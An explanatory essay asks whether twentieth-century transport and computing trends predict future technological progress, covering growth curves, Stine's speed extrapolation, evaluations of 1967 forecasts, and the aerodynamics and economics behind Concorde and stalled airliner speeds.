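# Do the transport and computing breakthroughs of the twentieth century predict the pace of future technology?

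## What is being compared, and how is the pace of technology measured?

Technological forecasting is the attempt to estimate what machines will do and cost in the future, most often by extending a past trend. Two famous trends from the twentieth century lead to opposite expectations. Transport went from the first powered flight in 1903 to a Moon landing in 1969, after which most of its speeds stopped rising. Computing started later, has improved about a million-fold or more, and is still improving. Whether either history is a guide to the next few decades depends partly on why each technology sped up or slowed down, and partly on what people choose to measure.

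| | Milestones | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1903: first powered flight. 1947: first level flight faster than sound. 1958: jet airliners begin regular Atlantic service. 1976: Concorde, a supersonic airliner, enters service. 2003: Concorde retires. | Airliners cruise at about the speed of the jets of the 1960s. |
| Cars | 1886: Karl Benz patents a petrol car. 1908: Ford launches the Model T. 1997: a jet-powered car breaks the sound barrier. | Traffic moves at about the speeds of the 1960s, and a growing share of cars run on batteries. |
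| Rockets | 1926: first liquid-fuel rocket. 1957: first satellite. 1969: first Moon landing. 2015: a booster lands intact after helping to launch satellites. | Operators reuse boosters routinely and orbit has become cheaper, but nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. |
| Computers | 1945: engineers complete ENIAC, an early electronic computer. 1948: transistors work in test circuits. 1958–59: integrated circuit. 1971: first commercial microprocessor, with 2,300 transistors. | The largest processors hold more than 200 billion transistors. |

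By the end of the century, the contrast between electronics and transport was plain. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay revisited a 1967 list of changes that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, thought almost certain before 2000. They did well on electronics, expecting real-time banking, fax machines and perhaps pocket telephones. If anything, they were too cautious, since they did not foresee cheap personal computers. They did worse on transport, expecting personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets and travel between the planets. Kay compared three Atlantic crossings: an ocean liner in 1939, a six-hour jet flight in 1969, and much the same flight with more comfortable seats in 1999. He suggested that one extraordinary sector may have led people to exaggerate how fast everything else was changing.

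### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that technology is speeding up or slowing down may be an answer to any of these questions:

- Does one technology's trend continue? An example is whether chips will go on gaining transistors at the old rate.
- Does the economy's overall rate of progress continue, across all industries together?
- Do new fields arrive to replace those that have stopped improving?

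Different measures of the pace of technology can give different results. Airliner speed has barely changed in sixty years, but we can't infer anything about the economy from that, because airliner speed is a very small part of it.

For the economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital in use do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of combined labour and capital input. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (BLS, 2026) reports that in private nonfarm business, output grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, leaving productivity growth of 0.8% after rounding. Because it is a remainder, it is only a rough measure of technical progress and includes any errors in measuring output and inputs. A common complaint is that statisticians miss improvements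 in quality. Kay thought this plausible but not enough to explain why American productivity rose less in the twenty-five years or so after 1970 than in the twenty-five before. To account for the slowdown, statisticians would now have to be missing much more than they used to.

Most technologies improve far more slowly than computers. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted the whole US patent system into 1,757 fields and estimated a yearly rate of improvement for each. According to a summary by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF, 2020), the estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 288.8% for one kind of network software, and more than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year. At 12.5% a year, a field doubles its performance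 in about six years. These rates are estimated from patents rather than measured directly, but they give some idea of how unrepresentative computer chips are.

Overall growth can also slow while individual trends hold. Nintil's blog post *No great technological stagnation* uses long data series on boilers and other energy technologies to argue that some curves are flattening but that no general slowdown began in the 1970s. Even if that is right, it does not refute Kay, because overall growth would still fall if spending shifted towards the industries that improve slowly.

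The arrival of new fields is a separate measure of pace, and the hardest to chart. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) lists where inventors concentrated their efforts over two centuries: first iron, steam, railways and textiles, then steel, electricity, engines and chemicals, then cars and aircraft, then electronics and polymers, and after the Second World War a group that included jets, antibiotics and the transistor. In Ayres's account, a field opens when someone gets past a long-standing barrier, then improves quickly and slows as it nears the next barrier. The breakthrough often comes from outside the field. Aircraft became a viable industry only after cheap electricity had made aluminium plentiful. Bell Telephone Laboratories began the search that led to the transistor because its executives feared that telephone relays would consume too much power. The transistor also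 solved the unreliability of vacuum-tube computers, though nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from vacuum-tube performance.

### Records, service and cost

Even for a single technology, the apparent pace of progress depends on which measure is used. Record performance is the best that any machine of its kind has achieved, such as the fastest aircraft flight. Service performance is what ordinary users get, such as an airliner's cruising speed. An American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft flew at about 2,190 miles per hour in 1976, nearly four times as fast as any subsonic airliner then or since.

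Record performance often comes before similar performance in passenger service. François Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research advisers, showed that combat aircraft speeds ran ahead of transport aircraft speeds from the 1920s onward, and described how forecasters use the first trend to predict the second. Hetman warned that the lag is hard to establish because the two kinds of aircraft rarely reach the same level of capability. Records are also weaker evidence of what passengers will eventually buy than of what engineers can build.

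According to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the cruising speed of propeller airliners rose from about 100 to 300 knots in 20 years. Jets entered commercial service at the end of the 1950s at about 450 knots, and most of the fleet in the late 1990s averaged about 500. Cruising speed therefore grew by about 5.6% a year in the propeller period and by less than 0.3% a year over the four decades of jets.

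Airliners stopped improving by that measure, but their operating costs kept falling. In *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, a study for NASA, Rosenberg and Thompson multiplied an airliner's speed by its number of seats. The product rose enough for the direct operating cost per passenger-mile to fall with each successive aircraft. At 500 knots, an aircraft with 150 seats provides 75,000 seat-miles an hour (in nautical miles), and one with 400 seats provides 200,000. Concorde, by contrast, more than doubled cruising speed but, as Ayres notes, used several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its subsonic rivals.

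Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) concede in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that no single number captures a technology's performance. A computer, for example, has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. They used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it allows comparison across very different products. They also admit that the unit itself changes, since a transistor inside a modern chip differs from a separate transistor of the 1960s.

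Trends in unit cost differ widely between technologies, but they can also mislead when the data cover only part of the cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared three sources of electricity. The real price of coal moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States generally became two or three times more expensive. Solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars, a factor of about 2,330. But the coal series covers only fuel, and coal plants became considerably cheaper to build. The solar series covers only modules, and the rest of a solar installation has fallen in price more slowly. The gap between coal and solar would therefore be smaller if the series covered complete power stations.

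Equal steps on a scale are also not equally useful. Ayres gives the example of iron furnaces, which must exceed about 1,540°C to refine pig iron into steel in bulk. Raising the best available temperature from 1,300 to 1,350°C was of little use, but going from 1,500 to 1,550°C made the steel industry possible. Another 50 degrees would again have been much less useful. A smooth curve of furnace temperature would not have shown which 50-degree increase mattered.

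### The growth curves

Growth is exponential when a quantity grows by a fixed percentage per period, which gives it a constant doubling time. If D is the doubling time, then

y(t) = y(0) × 2^(t/D).

Exponential change appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 40% a year. The general form of the law concerns cost, and Farmer and Lafond write it as p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt), where p(t) is the cost at time t and μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, halving roughly every seven years.

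An S-curve looks exponential at first and then slows as it nears a limit. The standard form is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L),

where L is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero. The turn comes at half the ceiling, and if t₀ is the date at which that happens, the curve is y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). A review of trend extrapolation, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), found that S-curves were the most common growth curves in the studies it covered. The logistic and the Gompertz curve, a lopsided relative, are the usual choices.

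The spread of a technology among users can also follow an S-curve, and the forum post *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* lists confusing this with improvement in the technology's performance as a common mistake. For example, the speed of jet airliners levelled off around 1960, but the number of people flying in them kept rising for decades.

An envelope curve is the line over the tops of successive S-curves, as one technology replaces another. Hetman's example for speed runs from express trains through cars and aircraft to rockets. Each machine's speed levels off, but the envelope keeps rising as long as new fields produce successors. Many published envelopes were straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but Hetman expected the envelope to become logistic eventually. Ordinary travellers' speeds rise more slowly than record speeds because travellers must first switch to the new machines. Ausubel,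 Marchetti and Meyer emphasize in *Toward green mobility* that new modes of transport spread slowly, adding speed as they displace the old ones.

The experience curve, or Wright's law, replaces the calendar with output. If x is the cumulative number of units that an industry has ever made, then

cost = a × x^(−b).

Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, as 1 − 2^(−b). The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives their learning rate as 20%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that rate, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in output, would reduce cost to 11% of its starting level. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* also reports an average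 of about 20% across several studies of solar panels, though the prices and capacities it lists for 1976 and 2019 imply a rate closer to 24%.

The two laws often fit the same data equally well. If cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g while cost falls exponentially at rate m, cost also follows an experience curve with b = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that this relation held closely across 62 technologies. The laws give different predictions when output growth changes, because Moore's law, read literally, has cost falling at the same rate regardless of output. Under an experience curve with a learning rate of 20%, an industry whose cumulative output doubles every two years cuts its costs by about 11% a year, while one whose cumulative output takes ten years to double cuts them by about 2%.

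### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

A long forecast depends heavily on whether it assumes an exponential or an S-curve, and the early part of a series gives almost no indication of which is right. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 with an initial doubling time of 5 years, under pure exponential growth and under logistic curves with two different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
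|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 40 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After 25 years, which is as long as many forecasts stay in use, the three figures are within about 3% of one another, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. Ten years after the lower curve passes its halfway point, the exponential is five times higher.

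*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early observations of a logistic curve carry a lot of information about its growth rate, k, and very little about its ceiling, L. Once the curve has turned, the reverse is true. In principle, three perfectly accurate points determine a logistic curve, but real data contain errors, and nobody knows beforehand that the process is logistic. The paper also constructs a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half of L, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point would not reveal L. Supersonic flight came close to this case. Ayres writes that engineers once assumed speed would rise more or less smoothly with engine power, until they found how steeply the power requirement climbs near the speed of sound.

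Fitting an S-curve instead of an exponential does not remove the problem, because the fit tends to err the other way. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints permit, and that noisier data make the bias worse. It recommends favouring the answer with the highest ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on the spread of technologies, finds that the bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the curve reaches that point in about year 44.

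Knowing that a limit must exist is also not enough to predict when growth will stop. Oil is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. He used a bell-shaped production curve, which corresponds to an S-curve in cumulative output. Sandberg and colleagues plot the many later forecasts that placed the peak in the near future, while world production kept rising.

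## What became of forecasts that extended the rising speed record?

Some forecasters of speed expected a limit too late, whereas oil forecasters repeatedly expected one too soon. The speed forecasts looked very successful at first. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, described an example in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He wrote that in 1953 members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the highest speeds that vehicles had reached over the centuries and extended the line. According to Stine, officers used the chart to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity, about 17,500 mph, late in 1957 and escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

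Most informed people expected a much slower pace. The introduction to Stine's essay lists some of their estimates. Shortly after Sputnik, the director of the Fels Planetarium expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine's own guess was 1967, but Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. The experts' forecasts soon improved. *Look*'s next timetable, in January 1960, correctly predicted people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. By then the experts presumably knew a good deal about the rockets that the American and Soviet governments were building.

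### How good is the evidence for the 1953 forecast?

The story would be more impressive if someone had published the forecast before Sputnik. Stine wrote four years after the launch, and later retellings cite no earlier document. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, takes the forecast from Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, which also discusses Stine's article. Stine did have a good potential source in Colonel William O. Davis, a former head of the Air Force office, with whom he was working closely in 1961. The general idea was also already in circulation. According to Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*, in February 1952 the novelist Robert Heinlein published a graph of human achievement rising ever more steeply.

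Extending aircraft speeds alone would not have given 1957 as the date for reaching orbital velocity. By Stine's figures, aeroplanes went from 30 mph in 1903 to Mach 2, about 1,320 mph at high altitude, in 1952. Speed therefore doubled every nine years, a rate that would have reached orbital velocity in about 1985. To get 1957, the officers must have included missiles, assumed faster growth, or both. So they were making a judgement about rockets as well as extending a trend.

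Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Stine does say that its makers wanted to persuade the Air Force to get moving on space flight, but an American planning chart can hardly explain why a Soviet rocket got there first. Luck is a more likely contributor, since the exact date depended on decisions in Moscow that no one could have predicted from speed records. A single remembered success is weak evidence for a method unless we know how many similar charts failed, so statisticians now run hindcasts on many technologies at once.

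### How a curve reaches infinity in 1982

Stine then extended the curve himself. He found that it bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so speed was growing faster than exponentially. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that the date might be too conservative.

An exponential never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes the same time and an infinite number of doublings would take forever. But suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the next 5 and the next 2.5, then all of them together take only 20 years. The simplest equation that behaves this way is

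dy/dt = k × y²,

where the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to y itself. Its solution is y(t) = 1 / (k × (T − t)), which goes to infinity at the date T. Some curves that are steeper than exponential, such as e^(t²), remain finite at every date. Only those whose doubling times shrink fast enough have a date T.

Stine's figures do show doubling times shrinking very fast. The table lists these times, calculated from the speeds in his essay with "late 1930's" taken as 1938, and shows what happened afterwards.

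| Period | Highest human speed (mph) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC to 2000 BC | 10 to 30 | about 18,000 years |
| 2000 BC to 1905 | 30 to 128 | about 1,900 years |
| 1905 to 1938 | 128 to 500 | about 17 years |
| 1938 to 1961 | 500 to 17,500 | about 4.5 years |
| 1961 to 1969 | 17,500 to 24,791 | about 16 years |
| 1969 to 2026 | 24,791 | no increase |

The essay contains no equation, but we can get Stine's date from a more general curve of the same type, y = C / (T − t)^p, where T is the year speed becomes infinite. The curve passes through 30 mph in 1903, 500 mph in 1938 and 17,500 mph in 1961 if T is 1982 and p is about 4.8. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because T is very sensitive to the choice of points. Moving the 500 mph point by one year, to 1939, changes T to 1978. Replacing the 1903 aeroplane with the 128 mph train that Stine lists for 1905 changes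 it to 1964. The 1982 curve was also badly wrong long before 1982, since it gives a speed of about 175,000 mph for 1969.

Stine, like Hetman later, recognised the main problem, which is that each kind of vehicle levels off at a practical limit and every further jump in speed needs a device based on a new concept. He saw that aeroplanes had begun to level off at about Mach 2 as drag and fuel consumption rose. If each new device multiplies speed by a finite amount, near-infinite speed by 1982 requires an endless series of new devices within 21 years. Stine had no candidate for even the first. He argued instead that since the curve had to keep rising, a major breakthrough must be coming soon, and he suggested that writers think about anti-gravity. But the curve had risen only because of earlier breakthroughs, so it could not be evidence that another was coming.

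Speed also has a physical limit, the speed of light. In *STINE*, a mailing-list post with an excerpt from his book, Broderick (1997) considers a 100-ton ship at 99.99% of that speed. Its kinetic energy would equal about 150 million megatons of TNT (Broderick's own figure is somewhat higher). Stine also had a curve for energy, from which he predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much as the entire sun generates. The sun's output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, is 71 doublings above the roughly 150 kilowatts of a 200-horsepower car engine. Starting from that engine, Stine's forecast needed a doubling roughly every three and a half months for twenty years.

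Stine's forecast for computers came true late, by the measure he chose, while crewed vehicles are still nowhere near the speeds he expected. He put the human brain at four billion circuits and thought that engineers might match this by 1970, in one large machine or several linked ones. The first commercial microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Single chips passed four billion in about 2011, though large computers built from many chips got there sooner. Matching the number of circuits is not the same as matching the brain. By 1986, according to Broderick, Stine had dropped his most extreme trends and was predicting only that people a century later would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature.

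### The exponential forecast and the human speed record

A more cautious forecaster in 1961 might have ignored the upward bend and assumed a constant doubling time. Going from 30 mph in 1903 to 17,500 mph in 1961 takes 9.2 doublings in 58 years, or one every 6.3 years. Another 65 years at that rate gives

17,500 × 2^(65/6.3) ≈ 22 million mph

in 2026, about 3% of the speed of light. The same line would pass the speed of light itself in about 2057.

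The actual record is 24,791 mph. As The Executive Brief's *Artemis II hits Mach 39* recounts, Thomas Stafford, John Young and Eugene Cernan set it on 26 May 1969, as Apollo 10 returned from the Moon. The exponential forecast for 2026 is almost 900 times too high, and its figure for 1969, about 42,000 mph, was already well above the record. Even a forecast made after Apollo 10 would have been far too high, because an exponential curve from 1903 to the 1969 record doubles every 6.8 years and gives about 8 million mph for 2026.

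Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, fell 127 mph short of the speed record set 57 years earlier. NASA officials gave its top speed as 24,664 mph, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot*. The two missions reached nearly the same speed because a capsule falling back from the Moon arrives at close to escape velocity whatever the state of technology. The record therefore mostly reflects how far from Earth people have traveled, and they have not gone much farther since Apollo. Artemis II reached 252,756 miles from Earth, according to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026). That broke the distance record set by Apollo 13 in 1970 by less than 2%. NASA's *Artemis II Return to Earth* (2026) gives the earlier record as 248,655 miles.

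Uncrewed craft have gone much faster. The fastest is the Parker Solar Probe. IFLScience's *Artemis II was expected to break several records* gives its speed as 394,736 mph, but it reached about 430,000 mph on a closer pass of the sun in December 2024. Even that is only about a fiftieth of the exponential forecast. Most of the speed comes from the sun's gravity, after flybys of Venus bent the probe's orbit inwards, so it doesn't suggest that passengers will soon travel nearly that fast.

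### Robert Ayres and the envelope curve

Envelope curves still have some value despite these failures. A specialist who watches only one technology may mistake its ceiling for the end of progress, and an envelope curve is meant to guard against that. In his 1987 report, Ayres borrows an example from the consultant Richard Foster about tyre manufacturing. The first $60 million of research on rayon tyre cord improved its performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25%, and the last $25 million by only 5%. By then nylon was already better than rayon, and polyester was improving quickly while nylon approached its own limits. A curve fitted to rayon alone would have missed both successors.

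Ayres, a physicist by training who became an economist, had defended envelope curves in a 1968 book chapter and a 1969 textbook. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) recalls arguing that the economy has so much inertia that the future is more likely to continue past trends than to depart from them. This is a reasonable starting point if successor technologies keep arriving on schedule. But the 1987 report had acknowledged that the exact timing of breakthroughs is very difficult to predict, and a forty-year delay would leave the envelope flat for that long.

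By 2006 Ayres no longer assumed that exponential growth would continue until 2100. He had reconsidered the economy and its use of energy, but did not return to the speed curve. He believed that much of past growth had come from converting fuel into useful work more efficiently, which made that work cheaper and so raised demand. In the United States, however, the greatest gains in electricity generation and car engines had come before 1970. Ayres attributed the slowdown to rigid institutions, regulation that protected established monopolies, and the fact that the easiest options had been used up. He then applied his old argument about inertia to the slowdown, and expected it to continue unless there was a huge scientific breakthrough or a radical change in government policy.

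The argument from inertia can therefore support a forecast of either rapid growth or stagnation, depending on whether the growth rate or its decline is assumed to continue. Ayres's new forecast, that American economic growth was almost certainly slowing and could soon stop altogether, did not do well either. A severe recession followed in 2008, but growth resumed, and American output after inflation is now more than 40% above its 2006 level.

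### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

A broader test is Kahn and Wiener's (1967) list of expected innovations, which Kay found so good on electronics and so poor on transport. Their employer, the Hudson Institute, also believed in extending trends. In an undated text, it argues that journalists and social commentators using simple extrapolation have often predicted the future better than very skilled scientists and engineers. *Toward the Year 2000* lists one hundred innovations to expect by 2000, including permanent lunar installations and inexpensive worldwide transport of people and cargo. The accompanying text mentions ocean crossings by rocket in twenty or thirty minutes. The list was better on computing than Kay allowed. Item 84 is a home computer that runs the household and communicates with the outside world, although Kay said the list had missed the personal computer.

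Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge all one hundred forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, each expert independently rated every forecast from 1, a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, which meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those in computers and communications were correct, and every other field scored below about 50%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

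It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred items. But it is much lower than Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on which the list rested. They also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds from about 17% to 83%, which suggests they gave each item on the main list a higher chance than that. Muehlhauser concludes they were hugely overconfident, though he allows that some of their wording is ambiguous.

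The computing forecasts may also have scored better because they were ambiguous. "Other widespread use of computers for intellectual and professional assistance" is easier to satisfy than "individual flying platforms". Still, other forecasters of the period succeeded and failed in the same areas. In 1952, Heinlein correctly predicted a telephone small enough for a handbag, but wrongly predicted that everyone would be able to travel through the solar system. Broderick notes that in 1973 the futurist F. M. Esfandiary predicted satellite phones and something like the internet, but also hypersonic planes that would reach anywhere on Earth in under forty minutes by the late 1980s.

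Albright's explanation is that by 1967 the technologies behind computing and communications had sustained trends of both rising capability and falling cost. He reached it after the results were known, and from one successful field out of nine, so it is an untested hypothesis. A long trend alone was not enough, because the speed record had also been rising for decades by 1967. Falling cost is the more promising half of the explanation, because as computing became cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with it, and their work helped keep the trend going. The fastest crewed vehicles were becoming more expensive, and by the time of Apollo only two governments could attempt a new record.

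## Why did airliners stop getting faster?

Military aircraft kept getting faster for years after airliners levelled off around 1960. The official airspeed record rose from about 26 mph in 1906 to the SR-71's 2,193 mph in 1976. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, reached 1,132 mph, about 310 mph above the previous record. The record had been rising by an average of 16 mph a year, so this was a 19-year jump. From then until 1965 it rose by an average of 129 mph a year.

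Both results depend on how the trend is drawn. AI Impacts treated the record as a straight line, but on an exponential trend the 1956 jump equals only about five years of progress at the earlier rate. The 129 mph average also seems to include the jump. Between the Fairey Delta 2's flight and the 1965 record of 2,070 mph, the average gain was about 100 mph a year. The record rose by only 123 mph over the next eleven years and has not changed in the fifty years since. At three times the speed of sound, air heats an aircraft's skin so much that Lockheed had to build the SR-71 largely from titanium. By the 1970s, missiles and satellites were also doing much of the work that air forces had wanted very fast aircraft for.

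The speed of airliners in service has changed by only about a tenth since the first jets. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives the specified cruising speed of the Boeing 707, a common jet of the 1960s, as 525 knots (604 mph), compared with 480 to 510 knots for airliners in 2009. Newer models such as the Boeing 787 are in the same range. These figures suggest a slight fall in speed, whereas the averages from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggested a slight rise. The two differ partly because the 707 could cruise at 525 knots but often flew more slowly to save fuel.

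### Drag, engines and the speed of sound

When an aircraft flies level at a steady speed, its lift equals its weight and its thrust equals its drag. The energy needed to fly a mile is therefore proportional to drag. Well below the speed of sound, drag has two main parts. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, while the drag from producing lift falls at the same rate, so total drag is lowest at an intermediate speed.

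That best speed is higher in thin air. At 40,000 feet the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft can fly about twice as fast for the same drag. Jet engines work well at such heights, which is one reason the first jet airliners were so much faster than propeller aircraft.

Airliners cannot keep gaining speed by flying higher, because they approach the speed of sound, which is about 574 knots at 40,000 feet. A Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it can exceed Mach 1 when the aircraft is flying at only about Mach 0.8. Shock waves then form over the wing. These turn energy into heat and disturb the air behind them, creating extra resistance called wave drag, which rises steeply as the aircraft approaches Mach 1. Sweeping the wings back delays the rise, but most large airliners still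 cruise at about Mach 0.85, just below the speed at which the steep rise begins.

Engines give airlines another reason not to go faster. A jet engine produces thrust by taking in air and throwing it out backwards at a higher speed. If V is the speed of the aircraft and Vₑ the speed of the exhaust, the share of the jet's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is

efficiency = 2 / (1 + Vₑ/V).

An airliner at Mach 0.85 flies at about 250 metres per second. With an exhaust speed of 600 metres per second, the efficiency is 59%. At 350 metres per second it is 83%, but the engine must then move much more air to produce the same thrust. High-bypass engines do this with a large front fan that sends most of the air around the engine's core instead of through it. The newest designs in 2009 sent up to 93% of the air around the core, according to the MIT School of Engineering.

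Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor at MIT, explained there that these engines are most efficient at lower speeds, so manufacturers prefer a slightly slower aircraft. A slower aircraft also needs less wing sweep, which makes it lighter and cheaper. The 707's wings were swept back by 35 degrees, and those of the later Boeing 777 by 31.6. Cruising at 490 knots instead of 525 adds about 25 minutes to a 3,000-nautical-mile flight. Airlines have generally accepted the longer flight to save fuel.

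### What the range equation shows about Concorde

The Breguet range equation, which takes its name from a French aviation pioneer, combines all of these effects:

range = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀/W₁).

V is speed and c is specific fuel consumption, the weight of fuel an engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust. L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. The logarithm appears because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so it needs less thrust and burns fuel more slowly.

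Speed is in the numerator, so flying faster would increase range if nothing else changed, but supersonic flight also changes c and L/D. The table applies the equation, with approximate values for Concorde and an early Boeing 747, to a cruise of 3,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from London to New York.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed, V (knots) | 1,150 | 490 |
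| Specific fuel consumption, c (per hour) | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7.3 | 17 |
| V/c × L/D (nautical miles) | 7,000 | 13,200 |
| Fuel burned, as a share of starting weight | 35% | 20% |
| Payload, as a share of take-off weight | 6% | 20% |
| Fuel burned per tonne of payload (tonnes) | 5.8 | 1.0 |

Concorde's engines burned almost twice as much fuel per unit of thrust as the 747's, but it flew more than twice as fast, so its ratio of speed to fuel consumption (V/c) was about 20% better. Its disadvantage in cruise was its lift-to-drag ratio, which was less than half the 747's. The calculation leaves out take-off, the climb through Mach 1 and reserve fuel, but its result is within the usual estimate that supersonic travel takes five to seven times as much fuel. *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85*, a blog post by MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights, gives a figure of four to five times.

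Concorde's small payload matters as much as its fuel burn. With full tanks, about half of its take-off weight was fuel and most of the rest was the aircraft itself, leaving about 6% for passengers and cargo. This made the design very sensitive to small errors. In the example above, a 2% fall in the lift-to-drag ratio would require extra fuel weighing about 0.6% of the aircraft's starting weight, or nearly a tenth of Concorde's payload. The same fall would reduce a 747's payload by less than 2%.

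Range was also a serious constraint. The American Spectator's *Mach Miracles* gives Concorde's maximum range as 4,500 miles and uses a journey from London to Rio de Janeiro as an example. A subsonic jet could fly the 5,800 miles directly in a little over ten hours. Concorde had to refuel in Washington and Miami, which lengthened the route to 8,800 miles and lost much of the time it saved by flying faster.

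### Concorde and the Boeing 2707

In 1959 a British government committee recommended building a supersonic airliner. It estimated a market of 150 to 500 aircraft and expected the cost gap with subsonic travel to shrink as technology improved. It chose a speed of about Mach 2 partly because ordinary aluminium alloys could withstand the heat at that speed. Britain wanted to rescue its struggling aircraft industry, and France wanted to depend less on American technology. In 1962 the two governments signed a treaty to build the aircraft together, which had no provision for either to withdraw.

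Concorde's original cost estimate was £150–170 million, and by 1973 spending was about five times that, partly because of inflation. The partners duplicated production lines and changed the design repeatedly as the aircraft's weight grew. Engineers also had little experience to draw on, because as late as 1963 no aircraft had spent more than an hour at Mach 2, and an airliner had to do so several times a day for years. Concorde went through more than 5,000 hours of test flights, over three times as many as the 747. The manufacturers built only 20, including prototypes, and only British Airways and Air France operated them in regular service. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers for just seven months.

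The American project was more ambitious. President Kennedy announced it in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am reserved six Concordes. Boeing's winning design, the 2707, was to carry about 300 passengers at close to Mach 3. Boeing planned wings that would swing outwards for landing and back for supersonic flight, but abandoned them because the mechanism was too heavy. The project depended on public money, and according to Arena Magazine's *The Dream of Speed*, Boeing stopped work in 1971 after 216 members of the House of Representatives and 51 senators voted against further funding.

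By then the sonic boom had also become a political problem. An aircraft flying faster than sound sends out shock waves that merge into two sharp pressure changes, which people on the ground hear as a loud crack or double thunderclap. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, not just where it passes Mach 1, so a flight across the United States could disturb millions of people.

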